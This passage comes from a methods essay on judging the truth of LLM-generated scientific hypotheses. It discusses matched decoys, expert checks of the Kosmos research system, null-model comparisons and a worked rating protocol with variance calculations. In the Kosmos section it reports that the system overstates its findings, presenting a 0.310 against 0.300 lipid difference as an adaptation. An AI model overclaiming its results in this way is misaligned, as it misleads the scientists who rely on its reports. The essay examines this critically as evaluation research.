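A drop in scores shows that the judges give the evidence some weight. But if a judge gives a hypothesis 4.2 out of 5 with its own evidence and 3.9 with someone else's, most of the score does not depend on the evidence. A large drop is harder to interpret, because shuffling can produce evidence about an unrelated disease or gene, and a judge can notice that by comparing names without following the argument. The expert mentioned earlier who gave full marks for feasibility to a hypothesis built on corrupted papers had a harder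 task, because the final hypothesis still made sense. Even detecting every mismatch shows only that a judge can tell whether the evidence belongs to the hypothesis, and a hypothesis with relevant, well-ordered evidence can still be false.

### Decoys that are too easy

*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* addresses feature descriptions that are too broad. Suppose a feature responds only to dogs, but an LLM describes it as responding to animals. A sentence about tax law won't reveal the mistake, because the description correctly predicts that the feature will be inactive, but a sentence about cats will. The researchers therefore chose inactive examples that closely resembled the active ones, and these exposed faulty descriptions more effectively.

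Hypothesis decoys should be close in the same way. One possible source is the worst-fitting descriptions of real features. In Movva and colleagues' test on restaurant reviews, the phrase about responding to complaints came from the same LLM, instructions and feature as the better phrase about bills and refunds, but it predicted almost nothing. Another option is to shuffle the outcomes in a dataset at random and run the whole method on it. The LLM will then explain accidental patterns in the same style it uses for real ones. The researcher would check the resulting hypotheses against the real outcomes and discard any that happened to be true.

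Even these decoys can differ from the real hypotheses on the surface. The phrase about complaints has 17 words and the one about bills has nine. If length varies with truth across a whole set, raters can seem to discriminate without understanding anything. Suppose a panel endorses 80% of long hypotheses and 40% of short ones, whatever they say. If 90% of the true hypotheses are long but only 30% of the decoys are, then

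*H* = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76

*F* = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52

Raters who respond only to length therefore get a *d*′ of about 0.66, the same as the lenient panel in the earlier example.

The remedy is to pair each true hypothesis with a decoy of similar length and to match the two on anything else that might give the answer away, including specificity, technical terms, numbers, hedges such as "may", and the amount of supporting text. Rewriting only the decoys can leave traces that identify them, so it is better to have one LLM rewrite both the true hypotheses and the decoys with the same instructions, and then to check that each has kept its meaning.

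A researcher can test how well the decoys match the true hypotheses before recruiting raters. If half the set is false, a simple program that sees only word counts and other surface properties should not classify items correctly much more than half the time. People with no knowledge of the subject can try as well. If they succeed, the wording probably reveals the decoys, although some decoys may just conflict with common sense.

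Some decoys may also be true. A hypothesis can fail a significance test because the dataset was small or because it duplicated another hypothesis. If a share *e* of the decoys is really true, the measured false-alarm rate is

*F*(measured) = (1 − *e*)*F* + *eH*

For the strict panel, with *H* = 0.80 and *F* = 0.20, mislabelling one decoy in ten raises the measured *F* to 0.26. The panel then looks worse than it is, because some of the hypotheses it endorsed were true but mislabelled as decoys. A decoy therefore needs evidence against it, such as a precise estimate close to zero in a large held-out sample, not just a lack of evidence for it.

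## Checks against data, literature and experiments

Planted answers and decoys show how well raters judge statements already known to be true or false. To check a new scientific hypothesis, whose truth is still unknown, researchers have to repeat the analysis behind it, wait for later papers or run an experiment. These checks replace opinion with evidence, though often only in part.

### Kosmos and its 102 statements

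Kosmos is an AI research system that the company Edison Scientific released in November 2025. A scientist gives it a dataset and a broad question. For up to 12 hours, its LLM agents analyse the data, search the literature and propose hypotheses, and it then writes reports in which every statement cites either code or a paper. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, asked expert scientists to check 102 statements from three reports. The experts judged 79.4% of them accurate:

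| Type of statement | What the evaluator did | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Repeated the analysis independently | 85.5% (47 of 55) |
| Literature review | Looked for support in published papers | 82.1% (23 of 28) |
| Interpretation | Judged whether the inference was reasonable | 57.9% (11 of 19) |

The paper gives only percentages, so the counts are whole numbers that fit them. The researchers chose three reports they considered representative and drew statements from them at random. Evaluators could see the report and the dataset, but not the code or papers that Kosmos cited, so they had to find their own evidence. If an evaluator answered "unsure" because a statement was unclear, the researchers clarified it and asked for a definite verdict. This may have helped some vague statements pass.

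A rough 95% margin for the overall figure is

1.96 × √(0.794 × 0.206/102) ≈ 0.08

which gives a range of about 72% to 87%. The formula treats the statements as independent, but statements from one report share a dataset and a line of reasoning. Even a small correlation of 0.05 between the verdicts within each report would widen the margin to about 13 points. For the 19 interpretations alone, the simple margin is already 22 points.

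Interpretations probably fare worst because they go beyond the results they are based on. Evaluators noted that Kosmos tends to make overly strong claims. In one case, brain tissue from cooled mice had a slightly higher proportion of certain lipids than tissue from mice kept warm (0.310 against 0.300), and Kosmos presented this as an adaptation that could help preserve cell membranes.

Statements about mechanisms are the hardest to check because confirming them usually takes a new experiment, while an evaluator can simply rerun a correlation. For example, one conclusion from Kosmos was that cooled brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, rather than making new ones. The dataset recorded only the amount of each substance, so nobody could use it to confirm which process was active.

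The evaluators therefore had an easier question to answer about interpretations. They were instructed to assume that the context was correct, do no data analysis, and decide whether the claim was a "logically reasonable inference", which is close to rating its plausibility. The evaluator who marked the lipid claim "refuted" said that the information was insufficient and that further data might support the claim. Likewise, an interpretation marked "supported" could still be false.

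Edison Scientific's *Announcing Kosmos* says 79.4% of the system's "conclusions" are accurate, but that figure covers statements of all types. The conclusion of a scientific report is usually an interpretation, so the accuracy rate for interpretations, 57.9%, is the better guide. Mitchener and colleagues say each discovery Kosmos describes contains about 25 claims, of which about five would be wrong at the overall rate.

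### Comparing a claim with random genes

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation biology against **null models**, which show how good a result would look if there were nothing special about the claim. One hypothesis was that the activity of 12 genes predicts whether prostate cancer returns after treatment. They measured how well those genes predicted recurrence in 248 patients, then did the same for 5,000 random sets of 12 genes.

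| Claim | Result | Random genes or sets that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Five DNA-repair genes predict how strongly cells activate p53, a damage-response protein | Rank correlation −0.40 in 4 cell lines | 75.6% |
| The gene OGT predicts how far radiation represses one group of genes | Correlation 0.23 in 16 cell lines | 34.1% |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation activates another group | Correlation 0.70 in 16 cell lines | 0.39% |
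| Twelve genes predict recurrence of prostate cancer | Concordance 0.613; hazard ratio 2.46 | 1.7%; 37.4% |

The 12-gene result shows why the comparison with random gene sets matters. A hazard ratio of 2.46 means that the risk of recurrence was about two and a half times as high for each extra point on the gene score. The usual test, which compares the result with no association, gave a *p*-value of 0.007. But many genes are more active in fast-growing tumours, so even random sets can predict recurrence. More than a third of the random sets had an effect at least as large, and the small *p*-value is therefore little reason to think that these 12 genes have a special link to recurrence.

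The score looked better on concordance, which measures how well it ranks patients by time to recurrence. Only 1.7% of random sets matched it. Concordance may be the fairer comparison, because a hazard ratio also depends on how widely a score varies between patients. Nusrat and Nusrat called this hypothesis uncertain, the CDO1 finding well supported and the p53 hypothesis false. The OGT claim also failed, but it isn't counted separately because Kosmos had proposed it together with CDO1.

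The data did not support the p53 hypothesis, but "false" is too strong, because data from four cell lines could hardly have confirmed or refuted it. Four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 orders, and 18 of those give a correlation of at least 0.4, positive or negative. Even a perfect correlation, positive or negative, would occur by chance 2 times in 24.

The support for CDO1 is also weaker than it looks, because Nusrat and Nusrat used the same dataset as Kosmos. About 39 of the 10,000 random genes did at least as well as CDO1. If Kosmos found the gene by searching that dataset for strong correlations, it was bound to find one that did about as well. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that independent data or an experiment would be better. Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026), in *OpenScientist*, validated another AI system's hypotheses about multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in an external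 group of patients and used randomised data as a negative control.

### Research ideas before and after the work

In a 2024 study, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked specialists in natural language processing to review research ideas without knowing whether a person or an LLM had written them. The reviewers rated the LLM's ideas as more novel than the human ideas (5.64 against 4.84 out of 10, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, 2026).

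In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), the same team then tested whether the ideas led to better research. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea on a topic the researcher had chosen. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 an idea from an LLM system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher carried out the project, spending 103 hours on average, and wrote a short paper. They could change experimental details but not the core method. Fifty-eight reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then rated the papers and code.

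| Mean score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | LLM ideas, before | LLM ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores fell significantly more for LLM ideas than for human ideas on all four measures. The LLM ideas' final scores were also lower, but those differences were not significant when each idea counted once. Three of the four became significant when the researchers treated all 181 reviews as independent, which overstates the evidence because each project had four or five reviews.

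Before the experiments, many reviewers assumed that a method would work. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Afterwards, reviewers could see the results, and they noticed missing baselines and heavy computing requirements. Changes to the projects explain little of the drop in ratings. The projects for six LLM ideas dropped a planned human evaluation, but excluding those ideas did not change the conclusions.

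The way the system chose its ideas may also have contributed. It generated about 4,000 candidates per topic and used an automatic ranker to pick a few. Selecting so few from thousands favours ideas that look better than they are, and the human ideas were not selected this way.

The second set of scores also consists of reviewers' ratings, but they rate results. The effectiveness score comes closest to measuring accuracy, because reviewers judged whether the method had beaten established alternatives. A 3 meant that it was mostly on par with them and a 5 meant mixed results, so the LLM ideas' average of 4.13 suggests that their methods mostly brought little improvement. Counting the benchmarks on which each method won would depend less on the reviewers' judgement.

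The study also reports the correlation between the first and second ratings of the same ideas. For overall quality, it was −0.09 among LLM ideas and 0.16 among human ones. For effectiveness, it was 0.17 and 0.02, respectively. With only 24 LLM ideas, the true correlation for their overall quality could plausibly lie between about −0.5 and 0.3, so the early ratings might have had modest value, but they were clearly not a good substitute for doing the research.

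### Drug pairs in the laboratory

In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 for pairs of drugs that together would harm a line of breast cancer cells while sparing non-cancerous breast cells. It proposed 12 pairs of drugs approved for other conditions and gave a reason for each pair. The researchers tested every pair and calculated a synergy score, which is positive when a pair works better than the stronger of its two drugs alone.

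Five of the 12 pairs had positive scores, and three of those beat both positive controls, which were pairs of established cancer drugs. The researchers then gave GPT-4 the results, and it proposed four more pairs, three of which had positive scores. They also retested three of the successful first-round pairs, and all three were positive again.

These are real experimental outcomes, but it is hard to tell how much they owe to GPT-4. The controls were a weak benchmark, since one control pair of cancer drugs scored −2.59, below nine of GPT-4's 12 pairs. GPT-4 also chose the controls, and the researchers concede that it might have been wiser to do so themselves. Random pairings of the same 18 drugs would have been a useful null model, because if five in 12 of those also scored above zero, GPT-4's choice of partners would have added nothing.

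The antifungal itraconazole combined with the blood-pressure drug atenolol had the best first-round score, 4.83. GPT-4's explanation was that itraconazole would disrupt the cancer cells' membranes. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues think this came from the drug's effect on fungi, where it blocks production of ergosterol, a membrane component that human cells do not make. An expert could rightly have rejected the explanation and discarded the pair too. The pair was not retested, so its score may be partly luck, but the case is still a good reason to rate a prediction separately from the mechanism proposed for it.

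Another pair with a poor explanation did not produce a good result. GPT-4 justified it partly by cimetidine's ability to reduce stomach acid, which is irrelevant to cells in a dish, and it scored −3.06.

### Answers from later papers

Researchers can settle many more hypotheses with later literature than in a laboratory. Xiong, Xie and colleagues built the TruthHypo benchmark (*Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation*) from a database of relations between genes, diseases and chemicals extracted from biomedical papers. They gave LLMs knowledge from before 2023 and asked about relations that first appeared in papers from 2024 onwards. For example, a model had to classify a chemical and a gene as positively correlated, negatively correlated or unrelated. To reduce errors, the researchers kept only new relations that more than one paper had reported.

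GPT-4o, the best of the four 2024 models tested, was right 61.8% of the time from memory and 67.0% with help from the database and the literature. Always giving the most common answer for each kind of question would have scored 41%. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 43.2% from memory and 39.6% with help. Models were better at recognising that two things were related than at naming the relation.

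About a third of the 2,024 questions have "no relation" as their correct answer. As with decoys, some of these may be mislabelled, because the label means only that the database records no link.

The researchers used two experts to test a tool that scores how much of a hypothesis's reasoning is supported by existing knowledge. The experts saw 54 pairs of free-form hypotheses, one with strong support and one with weak support, and picked the one more likely to be true. They chose the better-supported hypothesis 59% of the time. Nobody knew which hypotheses were true, so this result measures how well the tool's scores match expert opinion. The benchmark provides better evidence for the tool. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on chemicals and genes was 61% overall, but 73% for answers with support scores above 80%. The benchmark could also measure how often experts endorse true and false relations, but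 the researchers did not use their two experts for this.

### Do experts' ratings predict outcomes?

Few studies, even in 2026, compare experts' ratings of LLM-written hypotheses with later outcomes for the same hypotheses. Bao and colleagues collected thousands of scientists' ratings of how likely such hypotheses were to be true, but no outcomes. Other recent work includes outcomes but tests models instead of people. For example, *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) compares five LLMs' forecasts with measured results for 288 ideas.

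The most direct test of experts used ideas from published papers. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed 25 specialists pairs of methods and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Five specialists judged each of 45 pairs. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing, although with so few pairs their true accuracy could be as high as 63%.

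Individual answers matched the majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to agreement between conference reviewers. Because each person's own vote counts toward the majority, five people tossing coins would match it 69% of the time. The specialists agreed only slightly more often than that, and their accuracy was no better than chance.

Experts may be able to tell when they can judge accurately. In *SciPredict* (2026), specialists predicted the results of experiments in the natural sciences and were right about 20% of the time. They were right 80% of the time on questions they considered feasible to predict without running the experiment, compared with 5% on those they considered infeasible. The study tested predictions of experimental results, not ratings of LLM-generated hypotheses, but it is a strong argument for asking raters whether they have enough information to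 judge.

*ShadowMiner v1* (2026) checked which of 100 generated hypotheses appeared in papers published after a fixed date. Judges had given the hypotheses that appeared higher average scores than the rest in some topics and lower scores in others. Of the hypotheses that judges labelled as already existing, 54% appeared, compared with 34% of those labelled new, though this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.071).

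A hypothesis can appear in a paper and still be false, since the paper may report that it failed. Whether it appears at all also depends on what scientists choose to study. *HindSight* (2026), which scores LLM ideas against later publications, has the same limitation and would count a correct idea that nobody pursued as a miss.

### The hypotheses nobody tests

Researchers usually test only the hypotheses that someone already likes. For *Hakken* (2026), a system that predicts biomedical discoveries, experts chose three of almost 3,000 prioritised hypotheses for laboratory testing, all with confidence scores above 0.8. This is a sensible way to look for a discovery, but it can't show how many good hypotheses the experts passed over. Medical researchers call the same problem *verification bias*, which arises when only patients with a positive screening test have the definitive one.

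Raters may also reject a hypothesis for reasons unrelated to its truth. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), experts recommended pursuing the AI-generated hypothesis in 76% of their reviews. Those who declined objected that the effects were intuitive or trivial, but such effects are, if anything, more likely to be real.

Suppose raters endorse 50 of 200 hypotheses and reject 150. A laboratory tests the 50 and finds that 20 are true. The raters' hit rate, the share of all true hypotheses that they endorsed, depends on how many of the rejected 150 are true. If none are, the hit rate is 100%, but if 60 are, it is 20 out of 80, or 25%. More tests of endorsed hypotheses would not narrow this range.

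Testing a random sample of the rejected hypotheses, as well as the endorsed ones, helps show whether raters can tell true hypotheses from false ones. Suppose raters endorse 50 of 200 hypotheses, and tests find that 20 of the 50 are true. If the laboratory also tests 30 of the 150 rejected hypotheses and finds three true, then about 15 of the 150 are true. The raters therefore endorsed an estimated 20 of 35 true hypotheses, a hit rate of 57%, and 30 of 165 false ones, a false-alarm rate of 18%. The ratings are informative because 40% of the endorsed hypotheses are true, compared with about 10% of the rejected ones. If both shares were 40%, selecting hypotheses by rating would be no better than selecting them at random.

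The estimate is rough. Three successes in 30 are compatible with about 3 to 40 true hypotheses among the 150, so the hit rate could be anywhere from 33% to 86%. A small laboratory might do better to test fewer endorsed hypotheses and more rejected ones.

The sample of rejected hypotheses has to be random, because researchers who pick the ones that look most promising on a second reading would overestimate how many are true. For laboratory tests of what genomic models have learned, *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (2026) similarly recommends sampling at random from every level of the score, registering the choices before the experiments begin, and reporting failures and inconclusive results as well as successes. The people running the experiments should not know which hypotheses the raters endorsed, or they may try harder to confirm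 those.

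## A rating protocol worked through with numbers

The study and counts in this section are invented for illustration. A team has 200 LLM-written hypotheses about why users prefer some chatbot answers to others and wants to know what share of them is true. The team mixes in 40 hypotheses that earlier experiments confirmed (the known-true controls) and 40 that earlier experiments refuted (the decoys), for a total of 280 items.

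*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) provides a precedent. Fifty people recruited online each looked at 20 questions from Chatbot Arena, each with two answers, and picked the reasons that might explain a preference between them. The options included both generated reasons and controls. People selected the generated reason more than 70% of the time, significantly more often than the controls, which provided a baseline for that endorsement rate.

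### The steps in order

1. Fix the claim and its reference standard, so that every rater judges the same thing. Each hypothesis names a property, such as opening with the conclusion, and claims that adding it to an answer wins votes. To test one, editors add the property to a set of answers, and new users choose between the edited and original versions 1,000 times. The hypothesis is true if the edited version would win at least 52% of such votes in the long run. The margin of error is about 3 points, so a known-true control must have won at least 55% and a decoy at most 49%.

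2. Split compound hypotheses, because a rater may believe only half of one. "Users prefer answers that open with the conclusion and leave out disclaimers, because this signals confidence" becomes two items. The part about confidence goes on a separate list, since the experiment can't test it. The team also removes duplicates, and 200 is the number left.

3. Edit all the items to one length and style, so that the wording doesn't give the decoys away. The same LLM rewrites all 280 in 12 to 18 words, without supporting reasons, and someone outside the team checks that the meanings have survived.

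4. Choose raters who could plausibly know the answer and have no stake in it. The team recruits 20 people who compare chatbot answers for a living and haven't seen the earlier experiments. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, notes that crowdworkers may have an LLM do the task for them, and that researchers increasingly ask knowledgeable people to mark specific problems in a text. On the other hand, van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019), in *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, favour large samples of ordinary readers, partly because experts' judgements predict readers' reactions only to a limited extent. The controls will show how well these experts know what users like.

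5. Have the raters study examples and write their own explanation before they see any hypothesis, because a suggestion would anchor them. Each rater reads ten pairs of answers, drawn at random, with the users' votes. The written explanations also let the team check later whether people mostly endorsed hypotheses that resembled their own.

6. Ask about truth, clarity and usefulness separately, so that a yes has only one meaning. The truth question is whether the edited version would win at least 52% of votes.

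7. Offer "cannot judge", so that people don't have to guess. The team counts this answer as not endorsing, for real hypotheses and controls alike. *H* and *F* then include the same habit as *A*, and the correction still works.

8. Add a prediction task on new cases, to find out whether the hypotheses help anyone. Each rater predicts the users' choice in 30 new pairs: ten without a hypothesis, ten with a real one and ten with a decoy. The team picks pairs in which only one answer has the relevant property, without looking at the votes. That gives 200 predictions per condition and a margin of about 10 points on any difference, so only a large benefit would show.

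9. Hide each item's source, so that opinions about AI don't affect the ratings. Raters know that some items are false, but not how many or which.

10. Randomise the order for each rater, so that fatigue doesn't fall on the same items every time. Everyone gets 14 items: ten real hypotheses, two known-true controls and two decoys.

11. Register the analysis in advance, so that nobody can choose a convenient rule after seeing the results. The registered plan says what counts as endorsement, which raters the team will exclude, and which formula it will use. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) deals with the practice in language research.

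The prediction task is the step researchers are most likely to skip. In a survey of 89 papers from two 2018 conferences, van der Lee and colleagues found three that tested whether generated text achieved its purpose. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) recommends moving from standalone quality ratings towards such tests, because many errors in generated text show up only on careful reading.

### From 150 endorsements to an estimate

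| Items | Endorsed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Known-true controls | 36 of 40 | *H* = 0.90 |
| Decoys | 14 of 40 | *F* = 0.35 |
| LLM hypotheses | 150 of 200 | *A* = 0.75 |

The correction for raters' errors gives

*p* = (0.75 − 0.35)/(0.90 − 0.35) ≈ 0.73

so about 145 of the 200 hypotheses are true. The raters discriminate about as well as the strict panel in the earlier examples (*d*′ is 1.67), but they lean towards yes. About 131 of the 150 endorsed hypotheses should be true, or 87%, compared with about 15 of the 50 that they didn't endorse, or 29%. The ratings are therefore useful for deciding what to test first.

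The estimate is much less certain than the endorsement rate, because *H* and *F* come from only 40 items each. The usual way to combine the three sources of error is the delta method, which works out how far a small error in each rate would move the result. An error of one point in *A* moves *p* by 1/(*H* − *F*), or 1.8 points. An error of one point in *H* moves it by *p*/(*H* − *F*), or 1.3 points, and one in *F* by (1 − *p*)/(*H* − *F*), or 0.5 points. Squaring these multipliers and applying them to the sampling variance of each rate gives

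Var(*p*) = [*A*(1 − *A*)/*n* + *p*²*H*(1 − *H*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *p*)²*F*(1 − *F*)/*m*₀]/(*H* − *F*)²

where *n* is the number of real hypotheses, *m*₁ the number of known-true controls and *m*₀ the number of decoys. As Edwards and colleagues note, Rogan and Gladen published this formula along with the correction. With the counts above, it becomes

(0.00094 + 0.00119 + 0.00042)/0.3025 ≈ 0.0084

The square root is 0.092, and 1.96 times that is 0.18, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.91. The interval for the raw endorsement rate would be 0.69 to 0.81, but it describes how often raters like these say yes, which isn't what the team wanted to know. In this example, the correction barely changes the estimate but makes the interval three times as wide.

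Even the wide interval is a little optimistic. In *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020) simulated about a million data sets and found that the traditional intervals, including Rogan and Gladen's, missed the true share too often. A Bayesian interval and a newer one by Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel contained it as often as they should. Lee and colleagues use the newer method, which first adds one success and one failure to each set of controls. For these counts, it gives an interval of 0.55 to 0.94.

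All these intervals assume one independent judgement per item. If three people rated every item, the team would take one majority verdict per item, because the 840 ratings of 280 items would not be independent. Near-duplicate hypotheses also violate this assumption. If the 200 hypotheses were 100 ideas, each worded two ways, and raters answered both versions alike, the margin would grow from 18 points to 21.

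Ratings from the same person are also related. This does less harm when each rater has the same mix of items, as here. Someone who says yes 10 points more often to every kind of item raises *A*, *H* and *F* equally, which leaves *A* − *F* and *H* − *F* unchanged. Differences in raters' ability don't cancel out, however. A cluster bootstrap accounts for them by drawing whole groups of related judgements at random, with replacement, and recalculating the estimate thousands of times. When Kim and colleagues estimated how often reviewers made the same criticism, they resampled whole papers 10,000 times. Here the team would resample raters, each with all 14 items.

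### How many controls

Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 recent papers that used people to evaluate LLM-written text, and found none that had used a power analysis to choose its sample size. The variance formula makes one easy:

| Real hypotheses | Known-true controls | Decoys | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 40 | ±18 points |
| 800 | 40 | 40 | ±15 points |
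| 200 | 160 | 160 | ±13 points |
| 200 | Unlimited | Unlimited | ±11 points |

Quadrupling the controls narrows the interval to between 0.60 and 0.86. It helps more than quadrupling the real hypotheses and takes 240 extra items instead of 600. But with only 200 hypotheses, no number of controls would bring the margin down to 10 points.

Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing a fixed number of controls between true ones and decoys, based on a pilot with perhaps ten of each. For 80 controls, the rule gives about 49 true ones and 31 decoys, because *p* is high and errors in *H* therefore matter more. This only narrows the margin by less than half a point. An equal split seems better, since readers will doubt the false-alarm rate most.

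With so few controls, a few answers can noticeably change the estimate. If two of the 36 endorsements of known-true controls had been rejections, *H* would be 0.85 and the estimate would rise from 73% to 80%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) includes a similar check for an LLM rater, in which changing seven of 600 labels reduced one difference between two conditions to zero.

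The team could replace the whole study by running its voting experiment on a random sample of the 200 hypotheses and counting how many were true. With a sample of about 24, the margin would also be about 18 points, and with 80 it would be about 10. Lee and colleagues made the equivalent comparison for LLM judges, asking whether human labels are better used to correct a judge or to estimate the answer directly. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tried was accurate enough to make correction the better use. Their formula implies that a judge with equal error rates on true and false items would need to be right at least 85% of the time.

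The rating study makes sense mainly when the controls already exist, as they do here, or when new tests would be slow or very expensive. It also measures how well the raters discriminate, which a handful of direct tests would not.

### If the real hypotheses are more persuasive

As explained earlier, the correction gives too high a figure if the LLM's false hypotheses are more convincing than the decoys. Suppose raters accept half of the LLM's false hypotheses. With *F* = 0.50, the corrected share is

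(0.75 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50) = 0.625

so the original estimate was about 10 points too high. Only 75% of the endorsed hypotheses would then be true, instead of 87%. In general, if the false-alarm rate is *F* on the decoys and *F*′ on the real hypotheses, the estimate is too high by

(1 − *p*)(*F*′ − *F*)/(*H* − *F*)

where *p* is the correct share. The division by *H* − *F* means that the same mismatch does more damage when raters discriminate poorly, a pattern that Fiedler also found for LLM judges.

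More controls do not help with this, because they would narrow the interval around the wrong figure. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* makes the same point about its own correction.

The hit rate can be wrong too. The known-true controls all won at least 55% of their votes, whereas many true hypotheses among the 200 may have smaller effects that raters are less likely to believe. In that case the estimate is too low. Edwards and colleagues suggest recalculating the result under a range of plausible values:

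| | *F* = 0.35 | *F* = 0.50 | *F* = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *H* = 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| *H* = 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The range in the table, from 0.50 to 0.89, is about as wide as the original interval, and it doesn't include sampling error. The team can defend the claim that many of the hypotheses are true, but "73%" suggests more precision than the estimate has. The best remedy is to take the decoys from the same LLM's refuted hypotheses, so that they are about as persuasive as the false ones among the 200. If the team can run new experiments, it should run them on a random sample of the 200.

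### A version for three raters and 30 hypotheses

Most research groups can't recruit 20 specialists. In Mei and colleagues' review, three was the most common number of raters among the papers that reported it. A small version of the study would add ten known-true controls and ten decoys to 30 hypotheses, have three people rate all 50 items independently, and take the majority verdict. It would leave out the prediction task. The other steps take little effort, and the team should keep them.

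Suppose the majority endorses 22 of the 30 hypotheses, 9 of the 10 true controls and 4 of the 10 decoys. The corrected share is 0.67 with a margin of 45 points, so the interval runs from 0.22 to the maximum of 1. That is too wide to support any claim about what share of the hypotheses is true. The study also can't show that one LLM writes better hypotheses than another, or that other raters would give similar answers. Even the evidence that these raters can tell true from false is weak, because a gap at least this large, in either direction, would arise about 6% of the time if they were equally likely to endorse true controls and decoys.

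The small version is still worth running for other purposes. It can expose unclear hypotheses, and if raters endorse nine of the ten decoys, their approval of the real hypotheses is very weak evidence for them. Asking raters to mark specific flaws, as Reiter suggests, would produce useful notes even from three people. Readers can interpret a modest claim such as "experts endorsed 22 of our 30 hypotheses, and 4 of 10 decoys."

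The recommended number of raters depends on the purpose of the study. Van der Lee and colleagues cite a recommendation of at least three raters when small groups of experts code texts in difficult tasks. They also cite a warning, meant for studies that use larger samples of participants, that most studies with fewer than 50 are underpowered. The 20 raters in the full version are enough to show whether the result depends on one or two people, but too few to say much about specialists in general.

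### Training raters until they concur

Practitioners disagree about how much to train raters. Detailed guidelines can increase agreement among raters. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) reports an experiment in which 60 people, randomly assigned to three groups, decided whether posts were hateful. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.20 among people who gave their personal view and 0.78 among those who applied detailed guidelines. The third group, which had a short definition but no guidelines, tended to rely on personal views.

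Mei and colleagues trained their coders for three weeks. The coders practised on ten papers, discussed their differences one to one with the lead researchers, and then coded five more papers with 73% agreement. They were answering questions that a reader can settle by looking at the page, such as whether a paper states the number of raters.

Others object to treating disagreement as a fault. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) reports that university courses still mostly teach students to resolve disagreements, even on subjective tasks, and explores whether students can learn to see these disagreements as meaningful. Van der Lee and colleagues point out that when the aim is to find problems in a text, low agreement can be informative because different people notice different problems.

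When raters judge hypotheses, it makes sense to train them only until they interpret the questions the same way. A study's guidelines can define hate speech, but they can't determine whether disclaimers reduce votes. If raters discuss that question until they agree, kappa will rise, but their judgements will no longer be independent, and they may all adopt the most confident person's mistake.

In the illustration, raters would practise on six items that appear nowhere else and discuss only what the questions mean. The team wouldn't tell them which practice items were true, because that could teach them to recognise how the team writes decoys. This would lower *F* on the decoys but not on the LLM's own false hypotheses.

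### What a paper should report

Mei and colleagues checked papers for 20 details needed to repeat an evaluation. The median paper gave seven. About half included the guidelines given to raters, and only 9% reported a standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval. Among papers with more than one rater, about half reported inter-rater agreement.

Two older templates cover much of the same ground. The checklist in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) includes a power analysis, a comparison with gold ratings and a discussion of what raters need to know. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) goes into finer detail, such as whether raters could ask questions during the task. A study of LLM-written hypotheses also needs to report its controls. A paper should give:

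- the exact wording of every question, the answer options and the instructions
- what would make a hypothesis true, and how the researchers established this for each control
- the full text of the hypotheses and controls, so that readers can judge whether the decoys were too easy
- how the researchers selected the hypotheses, including how many the LLM wrote and how many they discarded
- who the raters were, how the researchers recruited and paid them, what they knew about the subject, and whether any were authors of the paper
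- how many items each person rated, how many people rated each item, and in what order
- what evidence raters saw, what training they had, and whether they discussed their answers
- the number of endorsements and of "cannot judge" answers, separately for true controls, decoys and real hypotheses
- the corrected share with its interval, and how it changes under other plausible values of *H* and *F*
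- results of the prediction task, including those with decoys
- the registered plan and any departures from it, including excluded raters.

These details take little space. Mei and colleagues fit most of them about their own coding into one paragraph, and the item texts can go in an appendix. A paper with room for only one line should give the three counts: 36 of 40, 14 of 40 and 150 of 200. Readers can calculate the corrected share and its interval from those.
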